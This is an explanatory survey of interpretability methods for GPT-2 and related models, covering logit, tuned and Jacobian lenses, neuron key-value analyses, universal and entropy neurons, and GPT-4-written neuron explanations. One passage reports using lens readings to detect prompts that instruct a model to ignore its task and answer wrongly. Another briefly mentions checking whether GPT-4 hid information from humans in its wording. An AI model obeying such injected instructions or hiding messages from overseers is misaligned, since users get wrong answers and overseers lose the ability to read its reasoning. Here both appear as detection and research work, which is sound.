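The result isn't guaranteed to make sense. A network could make exactly the same predictions as GPT-2 but rotate the stream in every layer, and the lens would then produce gibberish. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't work like this. Because of the residual connections, a layer only adds to the stream, so keeping the same coordinates throughout is easier than changing them. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one.

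In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found evidence of this gradual refinement in Pythia 6.9B, an open model from EleutherAI. Each layer's update pointed slightly towards a lower loss at least 95% of the time. Deleting any single layer except the first had almost no effect on the model's predictions.

nostalgebraist tried the lens on GPT-2 XL, using the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as the text. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor". Later layers settled on "oregressive", which is correct. After "model with 175", an early guess was "million", and the final prediction was a comma. The right answer, "billion", never came first. Very early layers often gave nonsense, and the next ones gave words of a suitable type. By the middle of the network, the final answer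 was usually among the top candidates.

Another example tested copying. The text starts with "Sometimes, when people say plasma, they mean a state of matter" and continues with "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 XL predicts "plasma" as the next word, but the lens ranks it low until the last few layers. This surprised nostalgebraist, because the words "when people say" are an exact repetition. Part of the explanation may be that the lens decodes one position at a time, so it can't find "plasma" at the second "say" until an attention head copies the word there from its first occurrence.

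The post originally claimed that GPT-2 discards its input almost at once. Its evidence was that the KL divergence between each layer's decoded distribution and the final prediction changed abruptly in the first layer and smoothly after that. KL divergence measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another.

A commenter pointed out that KL divergence isn't a distance. It gives different answers in the two directions, so a jump in it doesn't show how far the vector has moved from the input. The same commenter and another reader suggested measuring against the input instead. nostalgebraist did so and added a correction: the jump was far smaller, and many input tokens kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000. The first "plasma" survived especially well. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare words so that later positions can copy them, but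 noted that the tokens of "GPT" in the abstract did not fit this explanation. This result is consistent with Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that information about the current word survives in all layers.

### The tuned lens

The logit lens works fairly well on GPT-2, but much less well on some later models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, even a modified version that keeps the model's last layer gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of 32. On BLOOM, another open model, the lens's top prediction in more than half of the layers is often the input token instead of a plausible next token.

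Belrose and colleagues also found that the lens consistently favours certain tokens. They averaged its predictions over a large sample of text and compared the result with the average of the model's final predictions. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. On the same measure, the final predictions of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by only 0.0068 bits. A change in the lens's top token from one layer to the next may therefore reflect the lens's bias rather than the model's computation.

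They suggest two causes. The lens replaces everything that the remaining layers add with zero, but the average of those additions may be far from zero. The coordinates also drift, so the same information can point in different directions in different layers, and rogue dimensions appear in some layers but not in others. The tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix $A_\ell$ and a learned vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

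$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)=\mathrm{LN}\big(h_\ell A_\ell+b_\ell\big)\,W_U$$

Training leaves the model fixed and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the decoded probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. Because the target is the model's own prediction, right or wrong, rather than the actual next token, training doesn't reward learning information that the model lacks. For GPT-2 XL, this adds about 2.6 million parameters per layer, compared with about 80 million for a separate unembedding at each layer.

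The tuned lens gave lower perplexity than the logit lens on every model family in the comparison, including GPT-2, and much less bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B. In one test on Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues recorded the layer at which the decoded answer to a question stopped changing. They expected this layer to be later for questions that the model had taken longer to learn in training. The correlation between that layer and learning time was stronger with the tuned lens on 8 of 11 tasks. On a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question, the correlation was 0.41 with the tuned lens and −0.10 with the logit lens.

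Another test used the way the decoded predictions changed from layer to layer to detect prompts containing an instruction to ignore the task and give a wrong answer. On yes-or-no reading questions, the tuned lens separated these prompts from normal ones perfectly (a score of 1.00, where 0.5 is chance), while the logit lens scored 0.61 with the same detection method. However, a simpler detector that used the vectors of one middle layer directly, without either lens, also scored 1.00, and it did about as well as the tuned lens or better on nearly all the other tasks.

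### Does the model use what a lens decodes?

When a lens decodes "million" from an early layer, later layers may not use the information behind that reading and may instead use other information in the same vector. Belrose and colleagues tested this for the tuned lens in Pythia 410M. They looked for directions in the residual stream where replacing the value with its average most changed the lens's output. They then made the same replacements in the model and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18, the rank correlation between the two effects was 0.89, and no direction with a large effect on the lens's output had only a small effect on the model's.

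This is good evidence that the lens and the model rely on many of the same directions, but it doesn't show that any particular intermediate guess contributed to a prediction. Testing whether "oreceptor" influenced "oregressive" would require removing it from the hidden states for that sentence and seeing what changed.

The trained maps also risk exploiting clues that the model hasn't yet used, because they learn to match the final output. Suppose an early layer records only that a text is about GPT-3. The lens for that layer could learn to predict "billion" after "175" before the model has computed that prediction. The logit lens can't learn such shortcuts because it isn't trained.

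Failing to decode information from a layer is also only weak evidence that the information is missing, as Kongmanee (2025) points out in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*. The tuned lens recovers predictions from GPT-Neo layers where the logit lens yields nothing useful. Kongmanee applied the logit lens to GPT-2 as it answered questions from three or five documents. When the relevant document was in the middle, the right answer took more layers to become final after it first appeared. He interprets this as extra refinement, but the logit lens can't show what the extra layers do, or whether the answer was already present in a form the lens can't decode.

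### Lenses in 2026

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a lens that measures an effect on the model instead of training a map to match its output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask how a small change to the stream at one position would change the final vectors at that position and all later ones. For a single text, the answer is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. They average it over positions and 1,000 texts:

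$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\mathrm{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The Jacobian lens then decodes $\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell J_\ell^\top)W_U$. The paper calls it a refinement of the logit lens. If the remaining layers added nothing, $J_\ell$ would be a multiple of the identity matrix, layer norm would cancel the multiple, and the two lenses would give the same result. Like the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens uses one matrix per layer to correct for changing coordinates. But it identifies words that the vector makes the model more likely to produce now or later, whereas the tuned lens predicts the model's next token.

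The two can therefore give quite different readings of the same vector. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "halfway", "done" and "thoughts", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last layers, the lens showed the next token instead, and in roughly the first third of the network its readings were mostly noise.

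The researchers also found that when they suppressed the vectors the lens identified, the model still wrote fluently but had difficulty with more complex reasoning that it didn't write out. This is stronger evidence that the model uses the decoded content than decoding alone can give, although much of it comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. The lens can only identify concepts that fit into a single token, and the paper describes it as an approximation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the decoded content to the part of brain activity that people can describe and control. The paper itself takes no position on whether the models have experiences.

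Another approach is to train a language model to explain activations in ordinary sentences instead of single tokens. One example is *Activation Oracles* (December 2025), which links back to nostalgebraist's post. A sentence can express much more than a ranked list of words, but the explaining model can also add information from its own training. Given a vector from the middle of the "plasma" text, it might write something true about physics that the vector doesn't contain. A fluent explanation therefore needs at least as much checking as a lens reading, and both can be checked by changing the activation and seeing whether the original model's output changes as expected.

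## What single neurons respond to and what they write

A lens decodes everything accumulated in the residual stream, but it doesn't show which component added it. The feed-forward blocks are an obvious place to look because they hold about two-thirds of the weights in a typical transformer layer, but in 2020 most research on transformers was still about attention.

### Keys and values

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed treating each neuron as a memory entry. They call a neuron's input weights its key, $k_u$, and its output weights its value, $v_u$ (unrelated to the keys and values in attention). The neuron's activation is $n_u=g(x\cdot k_u)$, and it adds $n_uv_u$ to the stream.

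The key detects a pattern in the preceding text, and the value raises the probability of tokens likely to come next. Earlier neural networks with explicit memories worked almost identically, except that a softmax forced the coefficients $n_u$ to sum to one. In a transformer, any number of neurons can be active at once.

The team tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, not on GPT-2. For each of 160 neurons, ten per layer, they searched the training text for the 25 sentence openings that activated it most. Graduate students then looked for patterns shared by at least three of those openings. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and an average of 3.6, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the openings. In the lower nine layers, most patterns were superficial, such as ending with the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, more of them were topics, such as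 television shows.

The team read the values by multiplying them by the unembedding, which amounts to applying the logit lens to a weight vector. They then checked how often a value's top token matched the token that followed the text that most activated its key. The match rate was near zero in the lower ten layers and rose to 3.5% above them, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess. The test is strict because it requires an exact match with a single example, but the great majority of neurons failed it even in the best layers.

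A block's top token also usually isn't determined by a single neuron. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the block's top token wasn't the top token of any of its neurons.

### What GPT-2's neurons promote

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, applied the method to GPT-2. Let $e_w$ be the unembedding vector of token $w$. If one leaves out layer norm, adding a neuron's output to the stream changes the probability of $w$ like this:

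$$p(w\mid x+n_uv_u)\;\propto\;\exp(x\cdot e_w)\,\exp(n_u\,v_u\cdot e_w)$$

The product $v_u\cdot e_w$ depends only on the weights, so a neuron promotes the same tokens in every text, and its activation $n_u$ determines how strongly. For example, if $v_u\cdot e_w$ is 0.5 for " tea" and the activation is 3, the neuron multiplies the odds of " tea" relative to a token it doesn't affect by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5.

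Annotators read the 30 tokens that each of 120 neurons in GPT-2 small promoted most and looked for patterns covering at least four of them. One neuron promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", and another promoted "which", "whose" and "whom". The annotators found that 37% of the tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 16% of the tokens promoted by random vectors with the same mean and spread. Geva and colleagues think 37% is an underestimate, because the annotators saw the tokens without context and many were rare words or fragments.

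Splitting a block into neurons made it easier to interpret. For the summed output of a whole block, 11.8% of the top tokens fitted a pattern other than punctuation and very common words, compared with 36.7% for single neurons.

A token can become the model's top prediction because neurons raise its score or because they lower its rivals' scores. To find out which, Geva and colleagues ran a 24-layer GPT-2 on 2,000 examples and recorded the ten largest neuron contributions in each layer. When a token moved into first place and stayed there, these neurons raised its score by 1.3 on average, and the strongest of them by 8.5. When a token lost first place, they changed its score by only 0.1 on average, so it lost because other tokens overtook it. The team concluded that feed-forward blocks work mainly by raising tokens' scores, although some neurons in the last two layers sharply lowered the leading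 token's score.

To test the token lists, they also picked ten neurons that promote words such as "safe" and "thank", and held their activations at 3 while GPT-2 continued prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3. When they instead chose ten neurons with an automatic toxicity score, the share of toxic continuations fell only to 52.7%. So at least some neurons have roughly the effect their token lists suggest when they are always on, though GPT-2 does not normally use them that way.

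In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended the reading to GPT-2 medium's keys and attention matrices. If the stream can be read as scores over tokens, so can anything the model compares it with, so a key can be multiplied by the unembedding too. Some neurons had a key and a value about the same topic, such as months or organs of the body. In about 5% of neurons, the key and the value shared at least 15 of their top 100 tokens. The key-value account doesn't require the lists to match, though. A neuron that detects " New" and promotes " York" would work as a memory with no overlap.

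This method requires no text, so it can't miss something because the sample was too small. It can also show what further training has changed. When Dar and colleagues trained the last three layers of GPT-2 small to classify film reviews, the changes in most groups of weights decoded to words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". The exceptions were the feed-forward values and the attention output weights, which is odd because those weights write to the stream. The method also assumes that a neuron's role can be expressed as a list of tokens, which isn't true of some neurons in GPT-2.

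### Neurons that recur in five replicas

If training produces the same neuron every time it starts from different random weights, the neuron is probably not an accident, and it may be easier to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in their 2024 study of GPT-2 neurons. They used replicas of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, five of each, which differ only in their random seeds. They ran the models on 100 million tokens and calculated the correlation $\rho_{i,j}$ between the activations of each neuron $i$ in one replica and every neuron $j$ in the other four. The score of neuron $i$ is its excess correlation:

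$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_{j}\rho_{i,j}^{(m)}-\max_{j}\bar\rho_{i,j}^{(m)}\Big)$$

The index $m$ runs over the other four replicas. The first term is the neuron's correlation with its best match in replica $m$. The second is the same quantity after multiplying each layer's activations in that replica by a random matrix, which approximately rotates them and turns every neuron into a mixture of neurons. This term provides a baseline, because some of the tens of thousands of candidates will match fairly well by chance, and mixtures of neurons will also correlate if two layers contain the same information. Suppose the best match averages 0.8 and the best mixture 0.25. The excess is 0.55, which suggests that the other replicas have learned this particular neuron. If the figures were 0.6 and 0.5, the excess would be only 0.1, which suggests that the replicas contain the same information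 but don't have a neuron dedicated to it.

Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, though they admit that there is no principled threshold. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed (1.27%, though the paper says 1.23%), compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small. One explanation they offer is that larger models have fewer universal neurons, but size can't be the whole explanation, because only 1.26% passed in Pythia-160M, which is about as large as GPT-2 small.

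Universal neurons also have large weights and are off most of the time but occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that detects one specific thing. In other neurons, the inputs to the activation function roughly follow a bell curve. A neuron's best match also tends to be at a similar depth in the other replicas.

The team wrote several hundred automatic tests to sort the universal neurons into families. Each test gives every token a yes-or-no label, such as whether it contains a digit, and measures how much of the variance in a neuron's activation the label explains. Neurons in the most common family each respond to a single word or part of a word, and most of them are in the first two layers. Some of these are alphabet neurons, which respond most to a single letter and more weakly to tokens that begin with it. The replicas had universal alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26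 letters.

Other neurons respond to the previous token, for example when it contains a comma, and these are most common in layers 4 to 6. Position neurons, mostly in layers 0 to 2, respond to how far into the text a token is, regardless of what it is. Syntax neurons respond to negation, plurals or verb forms and occur at all depths. Topic neurons respond to subjects or types of text, such as places in Japan, medical abstracts or non-English text. Topics are the hardest to test for automatically, so there are probably more topic neurons than have been detected.

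Some of these families seem redundant, because GPT-2 already has an embedding for every token and every position. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that single-token neurons extend the embedding, for example by treating " on", "On" and the "on" inside a longer word differently.

A neuron can respond to a topic only if attention has brought in information about the surrounding text. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a way to find such neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 small, mostly from the model's weights. Some attention heads in this layer attend broadly and pay little attention to content, so their softmax denominators hardly vary from text to text. If the denominators are measured on a sample text and treated as fixed, the combined output of these heads becomes a weighted sum over the surrounding tokens. The weights in this sum then show which contexts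 activate a neuron. One neuron found this way distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

### Universal neurons during training

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, looked for universal neurons in the five small replicas after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps (a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through training). They used 5 million tokens and compared one replica with each of the others separately, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with those above.

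| Training steps | Neurons with excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

The share of universal neurons grew by only a fifth between the first checkpoint and the last. Most of them must have formed in the first quarter of training, but the study has no earlier checkpoint to show when. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint remained so at the next. That figure exceeded 90% in the last two layers, while layers 2 to 5 were less stable.

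Nandan and colleagues also set neurons' activations to zero and measured the change in the output. Zeroing all universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, and those in the first layer had by far the largest effect. This fits the idea that many first-layer neurons extend the embedding, since every later layer would then depend on them.

They also report that removing all the non-universal neurons changed very little. Taken literally, this would mean GPT-2 small can do without about 94% of its neurons. They don't explain how that could be, and the result needs an independent check before anyone relies on it. The finding that universal neurons matter is more secure, although setting activations to zero can itself do damage.

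### From promoting to suppressing

Gurnee and colleagues also multiplied neurons' output weights by the unembedding, as Geva and colleagues had, to examine what the neurons write. In the second half of GPT-2 medium, almost every universal neuron had a clear effect on token scores. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a small set of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and leave the rest roughly unchanged. Suppression neurons lower the scores of a small set of related tokens, such as all those containing an opening bracket. Partition neurons divide the vocabulary in two, raising the scores of one group and lowering those of the other. For example, one neuron raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

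Prediction neurons become more and more common after the middle of the network. In the last few layers, suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them. The pattern was nearly the same in all five replicas and also appeared in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding but Pythia doesn't, so the shift isn't a side effect of sharing that matrix. Late feed-forward blocks therefore both promote and suppress tokens, which agrees with the negative scores that Geva and colleagues had seen in the last two layers.

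Suppression neurons are most active when the next token is one of those they suppress. A neuron that lowers the scores of years, for example, is more active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues think that these neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons together produce a better estimate than any one of them. On this view, a suppression neuron corrects overconfidence in a token without ruling it out.

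### The "an" neuron

GPT-2 has to predict "a" or "an" before it has produced the word that follows. In *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, Miller and Neo (2023) traced much of one such prediction to a single neuron. They used GPT-2 large because they couldn't find a prompt that made GPT-2 small predict " an". The prompt that worked first described picking a pear from a pear tree, then continued "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". GPT-2 large gave " an" a 64% probability of coming next. When they replaced "apple" with "lemon", " a" became more likely than " an".

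They then ran the lemon prompt but gave one neuron the activation it had in the apple prompt, a method called activation patching. With $D$ for the score of " an" minus the score of " a", the effect of the patch is

$$\frac{D_{\mathrm{patched}}-D_{\mathrm{lemon}}}{D_{\mathrm{apple}}-D_{\mathrm{lemon}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it restored the full preference for " an". Patching neuron 892 in layer 31 gave 0.50. Patching that layer's entire feed-forward block of 5,120 neurons gave 0.49, so the other neurons contributed nothing overall.

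The result comes from a single pair of prompts, but other evidence suggests that the neuron has a similar role elsewhere. In about 10 million tokens of varied text, " an" was GPT-2's top prediction more often when the neuron was more active, and always when its activation was highest. The neuron's output weights have a larger dot product with the embedding of " an" than those of any other neuron in the model. The word occurred 12,000 times in those texts, but GPT-2 large made " an" its top prediction only 1,500 times.

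The experiment identifies only a late step. To output " an", GPT-2 must in some sense have already selected "apple". Patching whole attention layers suggested that information about the apple tree reaches the final position around layer 26, but Miller and Neo say they can't fully explain how the model makes the choice.

Miller and Neo also searched for similar neurons using only the weights. The neuron that seemed most specific to " though" also promoted " however". In a stricter search, they looked for pairs of a neuron and a token that were each other's best match. For the top five pairs, the neuron's activation closely tracked how often GPT-2 predicted the token. They did not repeat the patching experiment on these pairs, and they note that other neurons, attention heads or later layers could weaken the link for other pairs.

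### Neurons that change confidence

Neuron 945 in the last layer of a replica of GPT-2 medium has the fifteenth-largest weights of any neuron in the model. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them is presumably useful, and a neuron in the last layer can affect only the output. Neuron 945's large weights were puzzling because its direct effect on the logits was the most uniform of any neuron in the model, and raising every logit by the same amount changes no probability.

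Gurnee and colleagues found that it works through the final layer norm. Suppose the neuron adds a vector $a$ to the final stream $x$, and the unembedding maps $a$ to almost nothing, so $aW_U\approx 0$. Leaving out the layer norm's learned constants and the subtraction of the mean, the scores are

$$\mathrm{logits}=\frac{(x+a)W_U}{\sigma(x+a)}\approx\frac{xW_U}{\sigma(x+a)}$$

The vector $a$ disappears from the numerator, but it still makes the stream longer, so the standard deviation $\sigma$ grows and layer norm divides all the logits by a larger number.

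If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling $\sigma$ halves the logits to 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The tokens keep their order, but the top one is less likely. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, rises from 1.20 to 1.47 bits, which is why such neurons are called entropy neurons. If $a$ is at right angles to $x$, it must be about 1.7 times as long as $x$ to double $\sigma$, which may explain why these neurons have large weights.

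When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at higher and higher values, entropy rose sharply while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. Another neuron, in layer 22, writes in almost the opposite direction and has the opposite effect. They also noticed cases in which a higher activation of the first neuron lowered entropy. Because they chose the activations themselves, the experiment does not establish what the neuron does on ordinary text.

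In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) set neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small to their average activation and measured how much the loss changed. They repeated this with the layer norm's scaling held fixed, which leaves only a neuron's direct effect on the logits. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons. In some of those cases, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

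They also found that the entropy neurons in GPT-2 small write almost exclusively to about a dozen directions in the stream that the unembedding barely uses. The unembedding has far more outputs than inputs, so it could use every direction. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several other models too, including LLaMA2 7B and Gemma 2B. The usual way of splitting the logits into one contribution per component would miss these neurons, because it treats the layer norm's scaling as fixed.

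One of the strongest, neuron 2378 in layer 11 of GPT-2 small, acts as a hedge against confident mistakes. When the team capped its activation at the average, the loss fell slightly on tokens the model predicted correctly but rose sharply on tokens where it was confidently wrong. In one web text, GPT-2 wrongly expected "Mes" to continue with "otherapy", and the neuron limited the resulting loss.

The neuron is especially active when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues fed GPT-2 small 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens, which makes the second half very predictable. When they capped the neuron's activation in the second half, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%. When they forced three induction heads, which help GPT-2 continue repeated text, to attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation dropped almost to its level in the first half. The heads that make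 GPT-2 confident about a repetition therefore also activate a neuron that limits this confidence.

A second type, token frequency neurons, adjusts confidence by moving the prediction towards or away from the overall frequency distribution of tokens. That distribution is close to the model's best guess when it has little information about what comes next. Stolfo and colleagues studied these neurons mainly in Pythia 410M, whose training data is public, and also found them in GPT-2 small. One neuron in Pythia moves predictions towards the frequency distribution by suppressing common tokens, which makes sense if the model otherwise predicts them even more often than they occur.

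### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A list of the strongest examples can hide this. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 8 on chemical names and 3 on baseball scores, in texts where the scores are fifty times as common. Its top 25 examples would all be about chemistry, but most of what it adds to the residual stream would come from baseball scores. A common explanation is that the model has more features to represent than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons (researchers call this superposition).

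Gurnee and colleagues expected universal neurons to be more likely than other neurons to have a single meaning, and most of those they examined did have a clear interpretation. But only 1% to 5% of neurons were universal, so they concluded that the single neuron is the wrong unit for understanding most of what a network does. They also cite Bills and colleagues, who had GPT-4 write explanations of neurons and found fewer good explanations for those in larger models.

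The low share of universal neurons is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the measure requires a one-to-one match. If one replica detects years with a single neuron and another splits them between two, all three neurons might fail the test, although each is easy to interpret. GPT-2 also has many neurons that appear to do the same job. One explanation Gurnee and colleagues consider is that these neurons respond alike to common inputs but each also responds to different rare ones. If so, even some universal neurons would be polysemantic.

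Single neurons seem easiest to understand in the first and last layers of GPT-2, where the residual stream is closest to actual tokens. The first layers have neurons that respond to particular words, and the last layers have neurons that make particular words more or less likely. The strongest evidence comes from late layers, because researchers changed the "an" neuron and the entropy neurons and observed the effects they had predicted. Much less is known about the middle layers, where a neuron might do something that a list of tokens wouldn't reveal, such as switching off an attention head.

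The usual alternative is to train a second network that finds more interpretable directions in the activations. It isn't clear how much this helps. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that ordinary neurons are nearly as interpretable as these directions. Many newer models have a different kind of neuron, whose activation is the product of two comparisons with the stream and can be strongly negative as well as positive. Such a neuron can promote a set of tokens in one text and suppress the same set in another, so a list of the tokens it promotes describes only half of what it does.

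## Explaining neurons with another language model

Geva and colleagues had people look for patterns in fewer than 300 neurons. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 (48 layers of 6,400), far too many to examine by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4, a much more capable language model, to write an explanation of every neuron and test how good each explanation was.

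### Explain, simulate, score

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team chose its examples. The team ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random 64-token excerpts and kept the five in which the neuron reached its highest activations. GPT-4 read these excerpts as lists of tokens, each with its activation beside it, and wrote a short explanation, such as "days of the week".

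To test the explanation, the team gave it to GPT-4 again, this time with new text and no activations. GPT-4 now had to simulate the neuron by predicting its activation at every token. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the predictions were whole numbers from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the real activations $a_{st}$ and the simulated ones $\hat a_{st}$, over every token $t$ of every test text $s$:

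$$r=\frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the simulated activations rise and fall in exact proportion to the real ones, and a score near 0 means the explanation did not help predict them. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that each score came from ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Neurons activate rarely, so random texts alone might give the simulator almost nothing to predict.

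Suppose a neuron activates on " stop" only after "don't", and GPT-4 explains it as 'the word "stop"'. With two short test texts, the activations might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

| Tokens | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| We / don / 't / stop / here | 0, 0, 0, 8, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 10, 0 |
| The / bus / stop / was / empty | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 10, 0, 0 |

The means are 0.8 and 2, the numerator is 64, and the denominator is $\sqrt{57.6\times160}=96$, so the score is 0.67. If the second text had been about a bus ride and had not contained "stop", the score would have been 1. Predicting 10 instead of 8 does not lower the score, because correlation does not depend on scale. EleutherAI discusses overly broad explanations with a similar example and notes that simulation scoring is biased towards recall, meaning that it rewards covering the activating text more than excluding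 everything else.

A correlation also doesn't show whether the simulator's mistakes would matter to GPT-2. Bills and colleagues therefore defined a second score, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, call the gold standard. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 runs, and measures how far the next-token probabilities move:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x,\,n=s(x))\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}\big(m(x,\,n=\mu)\,\|\,m(x)\big)\big]}$$

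Here $m(x)$ is GPT-2's normal output on text $x$, $s(x)$ is the simulated activation and $\mu$ is the neuron's average activation. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. The score is 1 if using the simulated activations leaves GPT-2's predictions unchanged, and 0 if it changes them as much as using the constant average does. Computing this score takes a lot of compute, so the team mostly relied on the correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable proxy. They also checked that people prefer the higher-scoring explanations, in case GPT-4 was passing information to the simulator in wording that is meaningless to humans.

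### Why most explanations scored poorly

The explanations scored about 0.15 on average, with lower scores in deeper layers, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024). OpenAI reports that over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but that most of these neurons were not very interesting. Huang and colleagues count about 1,700 such neurons in the released data. The method did worse on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

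Low scores could mean that GPT-4 writes bad explanations, that it simulates badly, or that the neurons have no short explanation. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4, but theirs scored low too. Changing the prompt made little difference. Lee and colleagues tried a simpler one, which showed the plain text followed by a list of the most activating tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, it raised the average for random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the average went from 0.121 to 0.124, which is within the noise, although the new prompt was less than half as long. (Lee and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the simulator throughout, so their scores aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's.)

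Bills and colleagues' experiment with directions, which are weighted mixtures of neurons, is the best evidence that explanations score poorly partly because they describe single neurons. They started with random directions in layer 10 and alternated between having GPT-4 explain a direction and adjusting the direction to fit its explanation better. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons, so GPT-4 can evidently explain and simulate some of what GPT-2 represents. However, the procedure selects directions for high scores, and a direction that is easy to describe may play no important role in the model.

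The team found some neurons with less obvious roles, including ones for similes and one for breaks in a pattern. One method for finding them compared each neuron's activations with predictions from a simple table that used only the current token. GPT-4 failed to explain many of the interesting neurons correctly. Explanation scores improved when it generated possible counterexamples to its explanation and revised the explanation based on the neuron's responses to them.

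OpenAI acknowledged limits to the method. A neuron may be polysemantic, or may respond to a concept that people have no word for. The explanations only describe a correlation with the input text, so even a high-scoring one could fail on unusual text. They also don't cover a neuron's effects. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on full stops could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or counting sentences.

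### Testing the best explanations

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the neurons with scores of at least 0.8. They took each explanation to mean that the neuron activates on every input the explanation describes and on no others. To test whether the neuron activated on every such input, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. To test whether it activated on anything else, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the explanation. They checked the test sentences by hand and found that over 95% were valid.

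The neuron activated on 64% of the inputs that fitted its explanation (precision). The explanation covered only half of the inputs that activated the neuron (recall). The average F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56, compared with 0 when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons.

The neuron labelled "days of the week" shows both kinds of error. It consistently activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and failed to activate on some days of the week that did not follow "on". Another neuron, labelled as responding to small or minor changes, activated about as strongly on words such as "drastic" and "enormous". In most of the errors, though, the extra inputs were unrelated to the explanation but formed a coherent group of their own, as expected of a polysemantic neuron.

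The recall measure is somewhat strict, because it counts any activation above zero. OpenAI had claimed only that an explanation scoring 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity, so weak responses to other things don't contradict that claim. The precision figure is a more serious problem, because in about a third of cases the neuron did not activate at all on an input that fit its explanation.

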